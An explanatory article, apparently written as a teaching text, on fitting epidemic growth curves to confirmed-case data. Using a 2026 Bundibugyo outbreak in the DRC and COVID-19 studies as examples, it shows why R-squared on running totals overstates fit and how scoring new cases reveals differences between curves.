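# Testing epidemic growth curves against confirmed-case data: R-squared, normalised error and confidence bands

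## Confirmed-case counts, growth curves and how a curve is fitted

In epidemiology, a growth curve is a formula that gives the expected number of cases at each point in an outbreak. Its shape depends on a few adjustable numbers called parameters. Health authorities publish how many people have tested positive so far. An analyst picks a formula, adjusts the parameters until the curve runs close to the published counts, and uses it to estimate how fast the outbreak is growing, whether it is slowing and how large it might become.

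Judging a fitted curve is harder than producing one. Common measures are R-squared, some form of normalised root mean square error, and the share of points inside a confidence band around the curve. Each compares the curve with something different, and all of them depend on the cases included, the formula chosen and the method used to fit it.

The health ministry of the Democratic Republic of the Congo announced on 15 May 2026 that Bundibugyo virus disease had broken out in the north-east of the country. This form of Ebola disease had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment. Two months later the country had confirmed 2,073 cases and 796 deaths. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) fitted four growth curves to those two months of confirmed cases and published the parameters, so anyone with a calculator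 can check the curves.

### Confirmed cases, running totals and new cases

Counting cases requires a case definition, which *Lesson 1* of an introductory course by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) describes as a set of standard criteria for deciding whether a person has a particular disease. Many definitions have grades of certainty, so a patient may be classed as suspected or probable until the laboratory result is known, and then as confirmed or "not a case". Confirmation usually requires a laboratory test, but under the 1996 US definition of measles, people who had the typical illness and a known link to another case also counted as confirmed cases.

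In the Congolese series, a confirmed case is any person whose sample tests positive for the genetic material of Bundibugyo virus at the national reference laboratory or one of its mobile units. A single positive test is not enough under the *Ebola disease interim case definition for reporting in the EU/EEA*, which the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control wrote for the same outbreak. That definition requires sequencing, a second test on a different part of the genome, or isolation of the virus from the specimen.

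The number of confirmed cases depends on laboratory capacity as well as on how far the virus has spread, because people are counted only once they have been found and tested. *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease* (Akem and Oben, 2026) reports that by 27 May 2026 the country had 125 confirmed cases and 906 suspected ones, and that 126 of the 774 samples collected had not yet been tested.

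Authorities report confirmed cases in two forms. The running total, or cumulative count, is the number of cases confirmed up to a given date. New cases, or incidence, are the cases confirmed within one day, week or other interval. Adding up the new cases gives the running total, and subtracting one running total from the next gives the new cases back:

new cases between t₁ and t₂ = C(t₂) − C(t₁)

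where C(t) is the running total at time t. In formulas for smooth curves the slope of C, written C′(t), plays the part of new cases per day. Liyanage, Chowell and colleagues (2025), in *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting*, use this notation, and it is common elsewhere. ("Phenomenological growth model" is the technical name for a growth curve.)

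On a graph, new cases rise and fall, while the running total only climbs, unless officials withdraw cases they had counted earlier. The total climbs most steeply when new cases peak. This point is the inflection, where the curve stops bending upwards and starts to level off. If new cases are calculated by subtracting one total from the next, a correction to old records shows up as if it were new cases. Mwenebitu and colleagues therefore do not treat every difference between two reports as new infections.

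### Five curves and where they bend

The exponential curve is

C(t) = a exp(bt)

Here a is the running total at t = 0 and b is the proportional growth per day, so b = 0.04 means about 4 per cent more cases each day. The total doubles every ln(2)/b days, whatever its size, and the curve has no inflection point or upper limit. Ma (2020), in *Estimating epidemic exponential growth rate and basic reproduction number*, shows why outbreaks tend to grow exponentially at first. While almost everyone is still susceptible, each infected person infects others at a steady rate, so new infections stay proportional to existing ones. That ratio falls once fewer people are susceptible or people change their behaviour.

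Quadratic growth is slower:

C(t) = c₀ + c₁t + c₂t²

The starting level is c₀, the initial daily increase is c₁, and each day brings 2c₂ more new cases than the day before. A quadratic with positive c₂ has no inflection or ceiling either, but its doubling time keeps lengthening. *Piecewise quadratic growth during the 2019 novel coronavirus epidemic* (2020) reports that COVID-19 counts followed such a curve almost perfectly for about thirty days from 20 January 2020, which none of the recent models of that epidemic had predicted. Blanco, Stafford and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective Prediction of Future SARS-CoV-2 Infections Using Empirical Data*, then fitted quadratics and other curves to the running totals of 28 countries.

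*Is it growing exponentially fast?* uses an equation that covers both quadratic and exponential growth, C′(t) = r C(t)^p, where C(t) is the running total of cases and the exponent p runs from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the number of new cases is constant, at p = 1/2 the running total grows quadratically, and at p = 1 it grows exponentially. Values below 1 are plausible for a disease like Ebola, which spreads through close contact, because an infected person soon runs out of close contacts to infect.

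The remaining three curves level off. The logistic is the best known:

C(t) = K / {1 + exp[−r(t − t₀)]}

K is the final size, the level at which the curve flattens out, and r is the early growth rate. The inflection comes at time t₀, when C is exactly half of K. The curve is symmetric around that point, so new cases per day fall at the same pace as they rose. Its slope is C′ = rC(1 − C/K), which is exponential growth, rC, multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as C approaches K. The steepest slope is rK/4 new cases per day. The formula has some theoretical support. Ma, Dushoff and colleagues (2013) note in *Estimating Initial Epidemic Growth Rates* that the exponential and the logistic are the first- and second-order approximations to the growth phase of the classic SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and recovered people.

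The Gompertz curve rises fast and levels off slowly:

C(t) = K exp[−b exp(−rt)]

K is again the final size, and b sets how far below K the curve starts, since C(0) = K exp(−b). Unlike the logistic r, the Gompertz r is the rate at which proportional growth decays. That growth is br exp(−rt), so it starts at br per day. The curve inflects at t = ln(b)/r, when the total is K/e, about 37 per cent of the final size, and the slope there is rK/e. More than 60 per cent of the cases are then still to come, compared with half in the logistic.

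Papers can use the same letter for different parameters. *GrowthPredict*, a primer for a software toolbox (Chowell, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2024), uses r for the Gompertz curve's starting growth rate and b for the speed at which that rate declines, so its b is the same parameter as r in the Congolese fit.

The Richards curve adds a shape parameter s to the logistic. There are several ways to write it. One that follows *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of Zika in Brazil, with two of its constants merged into a single r, is

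C(t) = K / {1 + s exp[−r(t − t₀)]}^(1/s)

The curve has its inflection at t₀, where its height is K(1 + s)^(−1/s). When s = 1, this height is K/2 and the curve is the logistic. As s approaches zero, the height falls towards K/e and the curve approaches the Gompertz. Values of s above 1 put the inflection above K/2, which suits an outbreak that grows fast until late and then stops abruptly. This flexibility requires estimating a fourth parameter from the data along with the other three.

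A growth curve describes only the shape of a case count, whereas a transmission model simulates infections passing between people, using parameters such as the infectious period or the share of patients in isolation. For the same Bundibugyo outbreak, Mooring, Koval and colleagues (2026), in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus*, simulated chains of infection from a single first patient and could therefore compare isolating 20 per cent of patients with isolating 70 per cent. The growth-curve parameters K and r cannot represent that difference.

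### The Bundibugyo series and its published fits

The Congolese health authorities numbered their situation reports from 1 to 61. Mwenebitu and colleagues could obtain 53 of them and fitted their curves to 21. The paper's main table covers 13 of those 21, which are the first report plus the last available one in each successive block of about five. The other eight (reports 6, 14, 24, 34, 39, 49, 53 and 57) are in the appendix. Mwenebitu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not choose these reports in advance, and that using all the available reports could change the parameters.

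Time t is the report number, so t = 1 is 14 May 2026 and t = 61 is 14 July. The 60 steps between them cover 61 calendar days, so t is not quite a count of days, but the difference is too small to matter much. The last two columns below come from subtraction and division.

| Report (t) | Running total of confirmed cases | Increase since the row above | Average increase per step of t |
|---|---|---|---|
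| 1 | 8 | – | – |
| 5 | 51 | 43 | 10.8 |
| 10 | 105 | 54 | 10.8 |
| 15 | 263 | 158 | 31.6 |
| 20 | 381 | 118 | 23.6 |
| 25 | 598 | 217 | 43.4 |
| 30 | 782 | 184 | 36.8 |
| 35 | 933 | 151 | 30.2 |
| 40 | 1,118 | 185 | 37.0 |
| 44 | 1,274 | 156 | 39.0 |
| 50 | 1,528 | 254 | 42.3 |
| 55 | 1,792 | 264 | 52.8 |
| 61 | 2,073 | 281 | 46.8 |

The published parameters for three of the curves follow, with each inflection point calculated from the formulas above. The fourth, a Richards curve, was almost identical to the Gompertz curve.

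| Curve | Published parameters | Inflection |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a = 209.45, b = 0.0391 | none (doubles every 17.7 days) |
| Logistic | K = 2434.85, r = 0.0780, t₀ = 41.73 | t = 41.7, at 1,217 cases |
| Gompertz | K = 3511.99, b = 4.3745, r = 0.0340 | t = 43.4, at 1,292 cases |

The logistic and Gompertz curves have nearly the same inflection point, where growth is steepest, but their final sizes differ by more than a thousand cases. Most of that gap comes from the formulas. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point and a Gompertz curve at e times (about 2.7 times) its height there, so two curves with nearly the same inflection point must end far apart.

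The counts don't obviously bend at the fitted inflections. Both inflections fall between reports 40 and 44, when the total was rising by 39 a day, and it rose faster in all three later intervals in the table. Corrections to old records may explain some of the faster increase, and there are only 13 points. Still, a fitted inflection depends partly on the formula. Every logistic or Gompertz curve has an inflection, and the fit places it wherever the whole curve lies closest to the points.

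One fitted value shows how the formulas turn into numbers. For the Gompertz curve at t = 61:

1. rt = 0.0340 × 61 = 2.074
2. exp(−2.074) = 0.1257
3. 4.3745 × 0.1257 = 0.550
4. exp(−0.550) = 0.577
5. 3511.99 × 0.577 ≈ 2,027 (carrying the unrounded digits through)

Mwenebitu and colleagues give a fitted count of 2,024 for the last day. The hand calculation gives about 2,027, a small difference that one would expect from rounding r to four decimal places. The reported count for that day is 2,073, about 46 more than the hand-calculated value. This difference, the observed count minus the fitted count, is the residual.

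### Least squares

Where do numbers like K = 3511.99 come from? The usual method is least squares, which looks for the parameters that make the squared residuals add up to as little as possible. In symbols, it minimises

S = Σ [yᵢ − C(tᵢ)]²

where yᵢ is the observed count at time tᵢ. In practice a computer starts from a guess for each parameter and works out the fitted value at every date. It subtracts these from the observed counts, squares the residuals and adds them up. Then it changes the parameters a little, keeps changes that lower the sum, and goes round again until no small change helps. Squaring stops positive and negative residuals from cancelling out, and it makes large misses expensive: one residual of 50 costs as much as twenty-five residuals of 10.

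Two of the Bundibugyo points show the trade-off. The Gompertz residual is +46 at t = 61 and −51 at t = 50, where the fitted value is 1,579 and the observed count is 1,528. The squared residuals, 2,116 and 2,601, add up to 4,717. Raising K to 3,592, with b and r unchanged, would carry the curve through the last point. But every other fitted value would rise in the same proportion, so the residual at t = 50 would become −87 and their sum would rise to 7,569. The published curve misses the latest count because passing through it would have added more squared error at other points than it removed.

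No formula gives the best parameters for these curves directly, so they have to be found by searching. The search can stop at parameters that fit better than any nearby values but worse than some further away. To reduce this risk, the toolbox by Chowell and colleagues starts the search from many random guesses. Mwenebitu and colleagues used curve_fit, a standard routine in the Python library SciPy.

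Least squares can fit a line to any set of points, but treating that line as a statistical estimate with a margin of error requires assumptions about the residuals. The standard assumptions are that the errors are independent and have the same variance, and usually that they are normally distributed. Ma points out that case counts fit the first two assumptions poorly. People infected this week caught the disease from people infected earlier, so a chance excess of cases carries over into later counts. Running totals are even less independent, because each one includes all the earlier ones. The scatter of a count also generally grows with its size. Under the Poisson distribution, the simplest model for counts, the variance equals the mean, so typical scatter is about 7 around an expected count of 51 and about 45 around an expected count of 2,027.

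The Gompertz fit has residuals at those two heights. At t = 1 the curve gives 51 cases and the reported count is 8, a residual of −43. At t = 61 the residual is +46. Least squares gives these two misses nearly equal weight, although the curve is more than six times too high at the start and only 2 per cent too low at the end. The exponential fit is further off at t = 1, where it gives 218 cases. A least-squares fit to a growing outbreak can match the early weeks poorly as long as it stays close to the large numbers at the end.

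An alternative is to fit the logarithms of the counts, which makes residuals proportional, so a fitted value twice the observed count is penalised equally whether the count is small or large. Ma tried both methods on a simulated epidemic with a known early growth rate of 0.547 per week, fitting exponential curves to longer and longer stretches. The two methods could give different growth rates for the same data. On the longer stretches, both estimated rates fell as more weeks were included, and the fit to the raw counts depended more on the late weeks, when growth had already slowed. Maximum likelihood is a more thorough remedy, in which the analyst chooses a probability distribution for the counts, such as the Poisson, and finds the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

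Chowell and colleagues note that, under mild conditions, least squares still gives parameter estimates without systematic error in large samples, even if the analyst has the variances and correlations of the errors wrong. This result assumes that the formula correctly describes the average course of the outbreak, and 21 observations are not a large sample. The margins of error can be wrong even in a large sample, because they depend on those variances and correlations.

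### In-sample fit and out-of-sample error

Every residual so far is the distance between a curve and a point used to fit it. In-sample fit is how close the curve is to those points. Out-of-sample error is the distance between a forecast and counts that were not used in the fitting, usually because nobody had reported them yet. The forecast origin is the last date whose data the forecast uses, and the horizon is the time between that date and the date being forecast.

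Curves fitted to the same case counts can give very different forecasts. Blanco and colleagues fitted several curves to the first ten days of Portugal's COVID-19 counts in 2020 and extended each one to a later date, by which the country had reported 23,683 cases. The Gompertz curve gave 18,953, the quadratic 24,957 and the exponential 34 million, in a country of 10.3 million people. Nearly all of the difference between the three arose after the tenth day, where there were no data to constrain the curves.

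In the Congolese example the forecast origin is 14 July 2026, because the fits use counts up to and including report 61. The Gompertz curve's miss of 46 cases on that date is therefore a residual and does not directly measure forecast error. To get an out-of-sample error from the same outbreak, an analyst has to refit the curve without the last few reports and compare it with them, or compare the existing curve with counts from after 14 July.

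## What R-squared measures and why growth curves score high

R-squared, also called the coefficient of determination, compares a curve's squared error with that of a flat line drawn at the average of the data:

R² = 1 − SSE/SST

SSE is the sum of squared residuals, the quantity that least squares minimises. SST, the total sum of squares, is Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)², where ȳ is the mean of the observed counts. A curve that passes through every point has an R-squared of 1, one that fits only as well as the flat line at ȳ has 0, and one that fits worse has a negative value.

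A flat line is a very weak baseline for a growing outbreak. The 13 Bundibugyo totals average 839 cases, so the flat line stays at 839 from 14 May to 14 July. It is 831 cases too high at the first report and 1,234 too low at the last, and its squared errors add up to 5,634,719. Almost any curve that starts low and ends high will fit far better.

Mwenebitu and colleagues did not publish R-squared values. The values below are calculated from their published parameters and the 13 tabulated points, although they fitted the curves to 21 points. The straight line, −212.5 + 34.96t, is a least-squares fit to the 13 points, added for comparison. The last two columns show each curve extended beyond the data.

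| Curve | SSE | R-squared | Cases by 14 August 2026 | Cases by 14 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 238,600 | 0.958 | 7,640 | 3.0 million |
| Straight line | 107,400 | 0.981 | 3,000 | 8,350 |
| Logistic | 50,100 | 0.991 | 2,388 | 2,435 |
| Gompertz | 19,700 | 0.9965 | 2,898 | 3,508 |

All four scores look excellent, but the curves give very different forecasts. One shows the outbreak nearly over, another shows it growing by 35 cases a day indefinitely, and a third reaches three million cases within six months. The straight line scores higher than the exponential even though it gives −178 cases at the first report. Mwenebitu and colleagues used the exponential only as a benchmark for early growth, not for projections, but its score of 0.958 would not have shown that it was unsuitable for them.

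### A straight line fitted to a curve

Wrong curves can score high because of how R-squared is calculated, as a small example shows. Suppose the true course of an outbreak is y = t² for t between 0 and 1, observed continuously and without error, and an analyst fits a straight line to it.

1. The mean of t² is 1/3 and the mean of t⁴ is 1/5, so the variance of y is 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45. This plays the part of SST.
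2. The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of t and t², which is 1/4 − 1/6 = 1/12, divided by the variance of t, which is also 1/12. The slope is therefore 1. The line has to pass through the two means, 1/2 and 1/3, so it is t − 1/6.
3. The average squared residual is the integral of (t² − t + 1/6)² from 0 to 1, which is 1/180. This plays the part of SSE.
4. R² = 1 − (1/180)/(4/45) = 1 − 1/16 = 15/16, or about 0.94.

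The line implies a constant number of new cases per day, but the true number climbs steadily from zero. The line also starts below zero, and at t = 2 it gives 1.83 where the true value is 4. Watching the outbreak for longer would not lower R-squared. The best line over any period from 0 to T also scores 15/16, because stretching the axes multiplies SSE and SST by the same factor. A straight line fits exponential growth just as well over a short period, scoring 0.97 over two full doublings.

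Spiess and Neumeyer, in *A re-evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, the mathematical supplement to a simulation study, give the general version. With many observations, R-squared approaches

(V − M)/(V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true curve over the observation times, M is the average squared gap between the true curve and the best curve of the chosen type, and σ² is the variance of the noise. In the example above V is 4/45, M is 1/180 and σ² is zero, which gives 15/16 again. A running total that climbs from 8 to 2,073 has an enormous V. Both the misfit and the noise are small beside it, so the fraction stays close to 1 whether or not the formula is right.

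R-squared can fall even when a curve fits better, because it compares the curve's squared error with that of a flat line at the mean count. Over the last five Bundibugyo reports, the exponential's average squared residual is about a quarter smaller than over all 13. Its R-squared on those five is only 0.886, because the counts run from 1,118 to 2,073 and a flat line at their mean also fits more closely. This makes it hard to use R-squared to compare outbreaks with different ranges of counts.

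### Replacing the flat line

Hydrologists have the same problem with rivers. They score simulated river flow with the same formula, under the name Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, and many rivers rise and fall with the seasons every year. Schaefli and Gupta (2007), in *Do Nash values have value?*, describe mountain catchments where simply using the average flow for each calendar day already scored about 0.85. Their remedy is to keep the formula and put a better benchmark in place of the mean:

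BE = 1 − SSE(model)/SSE(benchmark)

For the Drance river in the Alps, a model with an ordinary score of 0.90 scored only 0.22 against the calendar-day averages. A model for the Lonza river had almost the same ordinary score, 0.92, but scored 0.62 against the calendar-day averages, a large difference between the two models that their ordinary scores didn't show.

With the straight line as the benchmark, the Bundibugyo scores fall from 0.9965 to 0.82 for the Gompertz, from 0.991 to 0.53 for the logistic and from 0.958 to −1.22 for the exponential. The line has a slight advantage because it was fitted to exactly these 13 points, but the new scores are still much easier to interpret. The Gompertz removes about four-fifths of the squared error that the line leaves, and the exponential more than doubles it. These scores still measure only the fit to past data.

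### Other quantities called R-squared

Spiess and Neumeyer count eight definitions of R-squared in the literature and note that software users often cannot tell which one a program prints. The common definitions agree for a straight line fitted by ordinary least squares, but they can differ for growth curves. Kvålseth (1983), in *Note on the R2 measure of goodness of fit for nonlinear models*, warned that researchers often calculated R-squared wrongly for power and exponential curves.

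The squared correlation between the observed and fitted values, usually written r², is the variant most likely to mislead. Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow any straight-line relation, so it is still perfect if every prediction is 500 cases too high or exactly half the observed count. Li (2017), in *Assessing the accuracy of predictive models for numerical data*, simulated predictions that were exact multiples of the observed values. The squared correlation was always 1, but 1 − SSE/SST was 0.33 when the predictions were 60 per cent of the observed values and −1.06 when they were 30 per cent.

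On the data used for fitting, squared correlation and R-squared tend to be close, because least squares has already removed most of the bias and set the scale. The Bundibugyo exponential has a squared correlation of 0.963 and an R-squared of 0.958. The difference matters much more for forecasts. A curve that levels off too early can still correlate strongly with the later counts while falling further below them, and squared correlation would not capture most of that error.

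Another variant divides SSE by Σyᵢ², the sum of the squared counts, instead of by SST. This compares the curve with a line at zero, which fits the counts even worse than a line at their mean, so the exponential's score rises from 0.958 to 0.984.

Analysts who fit the logarithms of the counts may also report R-squared on the logarithmic scale. For the published Bundibugyo curves, that gives 0.53 for the exponential, 0.76 for the logistic and 0.88 for the Gompertz. The curves and data are unchanged, but this scale measures proportional errors, so the first report, a very small count, affects the scores more than all the others combined. The lower scores are not more correct in general, but readers need to know which scale a paper used to interpret its R-squared.

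### Why "variance explained" fails for these curves

Textbooks often describe R-squared as the share of the variance that a model explains. That reading depends on splitting the total sum of squares into two parts. Each observation's distance from the mean is the sum of its residual and the fitted value's distance from the mean:

yᵢ − ȳ = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) + (ŷᵢ − ȳ)

where ŷᵢ is the fitted value C(tᵢ). Squaring both sides and adding up gives

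SST = SSE + Σ(ŷᵢ − ȳ)² + 2Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)(ŷᵢ − ȳ)

The middle term on the right is the "explained" part. In linear regression with an intercept, least squares makes the residuals add up to zero and leaves them uncorrelated with the fitted values, so the last term is zero and the explained and unexplained parts add up to the total. Least squares does not guarantee this for exponential, logistic or Gompertz curves.

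For the Bundibugyo exponential, the explained part is about 5.00 million and SSE is 0.24 million. Their sum is 5.24 million, but SST is 5.63 million, so about 7 per cent of the total belongs to neither part. Dividing the explained part by SST gives 0.89, while 1 − SSE/SST gives 0.96, and there is no good reason to call either figure the share explained. The gap grows when the exponential is rescaled to fit these 13 points as well as possible, so it is not caused by fitting the curve to 21 points and scoring it on 13.

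This is why some statisticians reject the measure for such curves. Minitab's *Why Is There No R-Squared for Nonlinear Regression?* (2014) says that the company's statistics program does not calculate R-squared for nonlinear fits because the research literature shows it to be invalid. Rejecting it entirely seems too strong. The score should not be read as a percentage of variation explained, but the formula 1 − SSE/SST still compares any curve with a flat line, and a smaller SSE on the same data still gives a higher score.

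R-squared can be negative, which is another sign that it is not a percentage of anything. Negative values can occur on new data. They are rare on the data used for fitting, because the exponential can produce a flat line with b = 0, and the logistic and the Gompertz can with r = 0. A properly completed least-squares search should therefore do at least as well as the mean on that data. If the score is still negative, the search may have stopped too early or the analyst may have restricted the parameters.

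### What happened when the true curve was known

Nobody knows the true curve of a real outbreak. Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) avoided this problem in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models* by simulating data from a known curve. They fitted a three-parameter log-logistic formula, which is related to the logistic, to an S-shaped curve from a laboratory method that copies DNA in repeated cycles. The fitted values at 26 time points served as the true curve. They added random noise at six levels, from 0.1 to 4 per cent of the range of the data, and generated 2,000 data sets at each level. They fitted nine S-shaped formulas with three to five parameters to every data set, including the formula that had produced the true curve.

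They compared several scores, among them the adjusted R-squared, which is meant to offset the advantage of extra parameters:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1)/(n − p)

where n is the number of observations and p the number of parameters. They also used AICc, a score that combines closeness of fit with a penalty for parameters, and converted it into Akaike weights. These weights add up to 1 across the candidate formulas and express how strongly the data support each of them.

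At the second-lowest noise level, the true formula had an average adjusted R-squared of 0.99998 and the ordinary three-parameter logistic had 0.99958. The Akaike weights for the same two formulas differed by about 16 orders of magnitude. At the highest noise level, all nine formulas still had an average adjusted R-squared above 0.99.

Adjusted R-squared was also poor at identifying the true formula. At the second-lowest noise level, it chose correctly in 43 per cent of the data sets, against 82 per cent for AICc. When it was wrong, it tended to choose formulas with four or five parameters. Its penalty for extra parameters is weak. In linear regression, adding a useless parameter raises adjusted R-squared about one time in three. At the highest noise level, the gap narrowed to 35 per cent against 49 per cent for AICc, because the noise obscured the differences between the formulas.

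Spiess and Neumeyer conclude that authors should not report R-squared for nonlinear fits and reviewers should not ask for it, or that authors should at least add AIC, AICc or BIC values for several candidate formulas. The evidence for the milder recommendation is stronger. Rounding R-squared removes the decimals that distinguish the formulas. A score of 0.99998 is about 0.00002 short of a perfect fit, and the wrong formula's 0.99958 is about 0.0004 short, so its squared error was roughly twenty times as large. Printing 1 − R² would have shown this difference but would not have corrected R-squared's bias towards formulas with extra parameters.

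Real case counts behave much like the simulated data. Molina-Cuevas (2020), in *Choosing a growth curve to model the Covid-19 outbreak*, fitted logistic, Gompertz and Richards curves to running totals up to 28 April 2020. For the United States, a three-parameter Gompertz had an adjusted R-squared of 0.9998 and a final size of 1.35 million cases, while a four-parameter logistic had 0.9977 and 1.04 million. The final sizes differed by about 300,000 cases, but the R-squared values differed by only 0.0021. The Akaike weights favoured the Gompertz by a factor of about 10³³, though this is surely exaggerated because it assumes independent errors, and the errors in running totals are not independent.

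### The case for R-squared

Chicco, Warrens and Jurman (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE, MAE, MAPE*, take the opposite view and recommend R-squared as the standard measure for regression in every scientific field, mainly because it is easier to interpret. A reader can't judge a root mean square error (RMSE) of 0.7 without knowing the units and the spread of the data, whereas R-squared has a fixed best value and a zero point with a clear meaning. It also allows comparisons between outcomes on different scales, such as two depression questionnaires scored out of 10 and out of 100. On the same data, R-squared always ranks models in the same order as RMSE.

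They also tested the measures on medical records. One test used data on 615 people, some with hepatitis C. They trained three prediction methods on a random 80 per cent of the data, scored them on the remaining 20 per cent, and repeated this 100 times. Random forests (a method that averages many decision trees) came first on R-squared and RMSE, but a single decision tree did better on two measures based on percentage errors. R-squared, RMSE and mean square error have to agree by algebra, so their agreement is only weak support for R-squared, although Chicco and colleagues count it in R-squared's favour.

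The argument works well for data like these. The patients come in no particular order, the average is a reasonable first guess for the next patient, and the methods were scored on patients who were not used to fit them. Fits to running totals usually have none of these features. Chicco and colleagues write that an R-squared value such as 0.8 clearly indicates a very good model whatever the range and distribution of the data, but a straight line fitted to the curve t² scores 0.94.

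In two of their constructed examples, the true values are the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and the predictions are perfect except for ten zeros. R-squared is −0.10 with the zeros at the end and 0.995 with the zeros at the start. They present this as a strength because the errors at the end are larger, but for an outbreak it means that a curve could miss the entire first tenth of the series with almost no drop in R-squared.

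The other example has 20 points scattered around a straight line. A polynomial that passes exactly through the first ten has an R-squared of 1 on those ten, while the correct line has 0.92. When the eleventh point is included, the polynomial's R-squared drops to −215. The wrong model scored higher only while R-squared was calculated on the points used to fit it.

### From a close fit to a forecast

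Early COVID-19 papers often did not test their curves on counts left out of the fit. In *Prediction and analysis of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2020) define R-squared as 1 − SSE/SST and say that the closer it is to 1, the more accurate the prediction. They first fitted three S-shaped curves (logistic, Gompertz and Bertalanffy) to the 2003 SARS outbreak, and treated the close fit as evidence that the curves could predict COVID-19. But they had fitted the SARS curves to the same counts the curves were supposed to predict.

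Their COVID-19 results show that R-squared is little help in judging a forecast. For mainland China, the logistic and Bertalanffy curves had the same R-squared, 0.9993, but predicted final sizes of 80,261 and 85,140. For Wuhan, the three curves scored between 0.9989 and 0.9991 and predicted final sizes from 49,852 to 57,447. (Fits to new cases scored much lower, in one instance 0.34.) The differences in final size are modest by the standards of epidemic forecasting, mainly because the outbreak in China was already ending, with 79,824 cases reported by 29 February.

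The disagreements are larger earlier in an outbreak. Blanco and colleagues found an average R-squared of 0.998 for Gompertz curves fitted to the early COVID-19 totals of their 28 countries, although two countries gave no usable fit, and judged many of the fitted final sizes unrealistic. *Short-term forecasting of the COVID-19 outbreak in India* used totals up to 20 December 2020 to forecast 4 January 2021, 15 days later. It reports an R-squared of 0.974 for the logistic and 0.988 for the Gompertz, and concludes that the Gompertz fits better. The forecasts were 5.09 million and 6.58 million cases. Each had a 95 per cent interval about 50,000 cases wide or less, so the intervals did not overlap and at least one had to be wrong.

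The same instability appeared within a single type of curve during Costa Rica's first month of cases. In *Using generalized logistics regression to forecast population infected by Covid-19*, Villalobos Arias (2020) refitted a Gompertz curve every day to the updated totals. The fitted final size was 1,310 on 25 March, 2,426 on 28 March, 887 on 1 April and 744 on 5 April. The 1 April fit had an R-squared of 0.9985. Villalobos Arias suggests that government measures may have reduced the final size. That is possible, but it would not explain why the estimate nearly doubled between 25 and 28 March. A generalised logistic curve fitted to the same totals gave almost the same final sizes each time, so the agreement between two well-fitting curves did not mean that their forecasts were reliable.

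## Fitting running totals compared with fitting new cases

Nearly all the high scores so far come from curves fitted to running totals. Running totals make a curve's fit look better than it is, because any rising curve easily fits them better than a flat line does, and because each total includes all the earlier counts and their errors.

### How errors build up in a running total

Let eᵢ be the error in the new cases on day i, meaning the gap between the reported number and the number expected that day. The error in the running total is then the sum of all the daily errors so far:

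Eᵢ = e₁ + e₂ + … + eᵢ

Suppose the daily errors are independent, average zero and have variance s². To see how the totals on days 3 and 5 are related, multiply their errors together: (e₁ + e₂ + e₃)(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄ + e₅). Products of errors from different days average zero. Only e₁², e₂² and e₃² are left, and each averages s², so the covariance is 3s². In general,

Cov(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) = min(i, j) s²

because two totals share the errors of every day up to the earlier date. The variance of Eᵢ is i × s², so the correlation between an earlier day i and a later day j is √(i/j). It is 0.71 for days 30 and 60 and 0.99 for days 59 and 60.

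Even if the daily counts meet the least-squares assumptions of independent errors and equal variance, their running totals violate both. The day-60 total has 60 times the error variance of the day-1 total, and it adds only one day's cases to the day-59 total, so the errors in those two totals are closely correlated.

Suppose an outbreak produces an average of 35 new cases a day for 60 days, and the reported daily counts scatter around 35 with a standard deviation of 10. An analyst estimates the daily rate by fitting a straight line through zero to the running totals.

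- The line's R-squared on the totals is about 0.998. On new cases the same line is a constant, so its R-squared is about zero.
- The estimated rate typically misses the true one by 1.4 cases a day. Averaging the 60 daily counts would miss by 1.3, so the estimate itself is nearly as good.
- The usual least-squares formula puts the typical miss at only 0.09 cases a day, about fifteen times too small.

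The formula is wrong here because it assumes the 60 overlapping totals are independent. The fitted line also tilts towards the accumulated error, so the residuals are small and the data look less noisy than they are.

The Bundibugyo residuals show some of this dependence. On the 13 tabulated totals, the Gompertz curve is too high at the first three reports, by 43, 37 and 51 cases, and later has runs of three misses in each direction. The correlation between neighbouring residuals is about 0.5 for the totals, compared with about 0.1 for the same curve on new cases. Both figures are rough because there are so few points, and a curve of the wrong shape can also produce runs of misses.

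### The Bundibugyo curves scored on new cases

The published curves can be scored on new cases without refitting them. Between two reports at times t₁ and t₂, a curve predicts an average of [C(t₂) − C(t₁)]/(t₂ − t₁) new cases per day. Between reports 55 and 61, the Gompertz curve predicts (2,026.7 − 1,789.6)/6, or 39.5 a day, while the reported average was 46.8. The 13 totals give 12 such comparisons, and R-squared compares the curve with a flat line at 33.8 new cases a day, the mean of the 12 reported averages.

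| Curve | R-squared on totals | R-squared on new cases | Expected new cases per day, reports 55 to 61 (reported: 46.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.958 | −0.24 | 79.3 |
| Straight line | 0.981 | −0.01 | 35.0 |
| Logistic | 0.991 | 0.40 | 32.5 |
| Gompertz | 0.9965 | 0.67 | 39.5 |

The four curves rank in the same order, but the differences between them are now easy to see. A straight line through the running totals means a constant number of new cases. That constant is almost exactly the flat line that R-squared uses as its baseline, so the straight line's score falls from 0.981 to about zero. The exponential fits the new cases worse than the constant does.

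Comparing new cases also shows an error that matters for the forecast. At report 61 the logistic total is only 4 per cent too low, but over the last six reports the curve gives 31 per cent fewer new cases than the country reported. The total looks accurate because most of it comes from earlier weeks, but the forecast depends on the current number of new cases.

Even the Gompertz score of 0.67 is weaker than it looks, because a straight line fitted to the 12 averages scores 0.74. That line rises by 0.63 new cases per day each day and never peaks. It does have an advantage, because it was fitted to these averages and the Gompertz curve was not.

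New cases are noisier than running totals, so even the correct curve would score below 1. How far below depends on the noise and the length of the intervals, so scores of 0.67 and 0.40 don't by themselves show whether a curve is adequate.

### China's quadratic curve in February 2020

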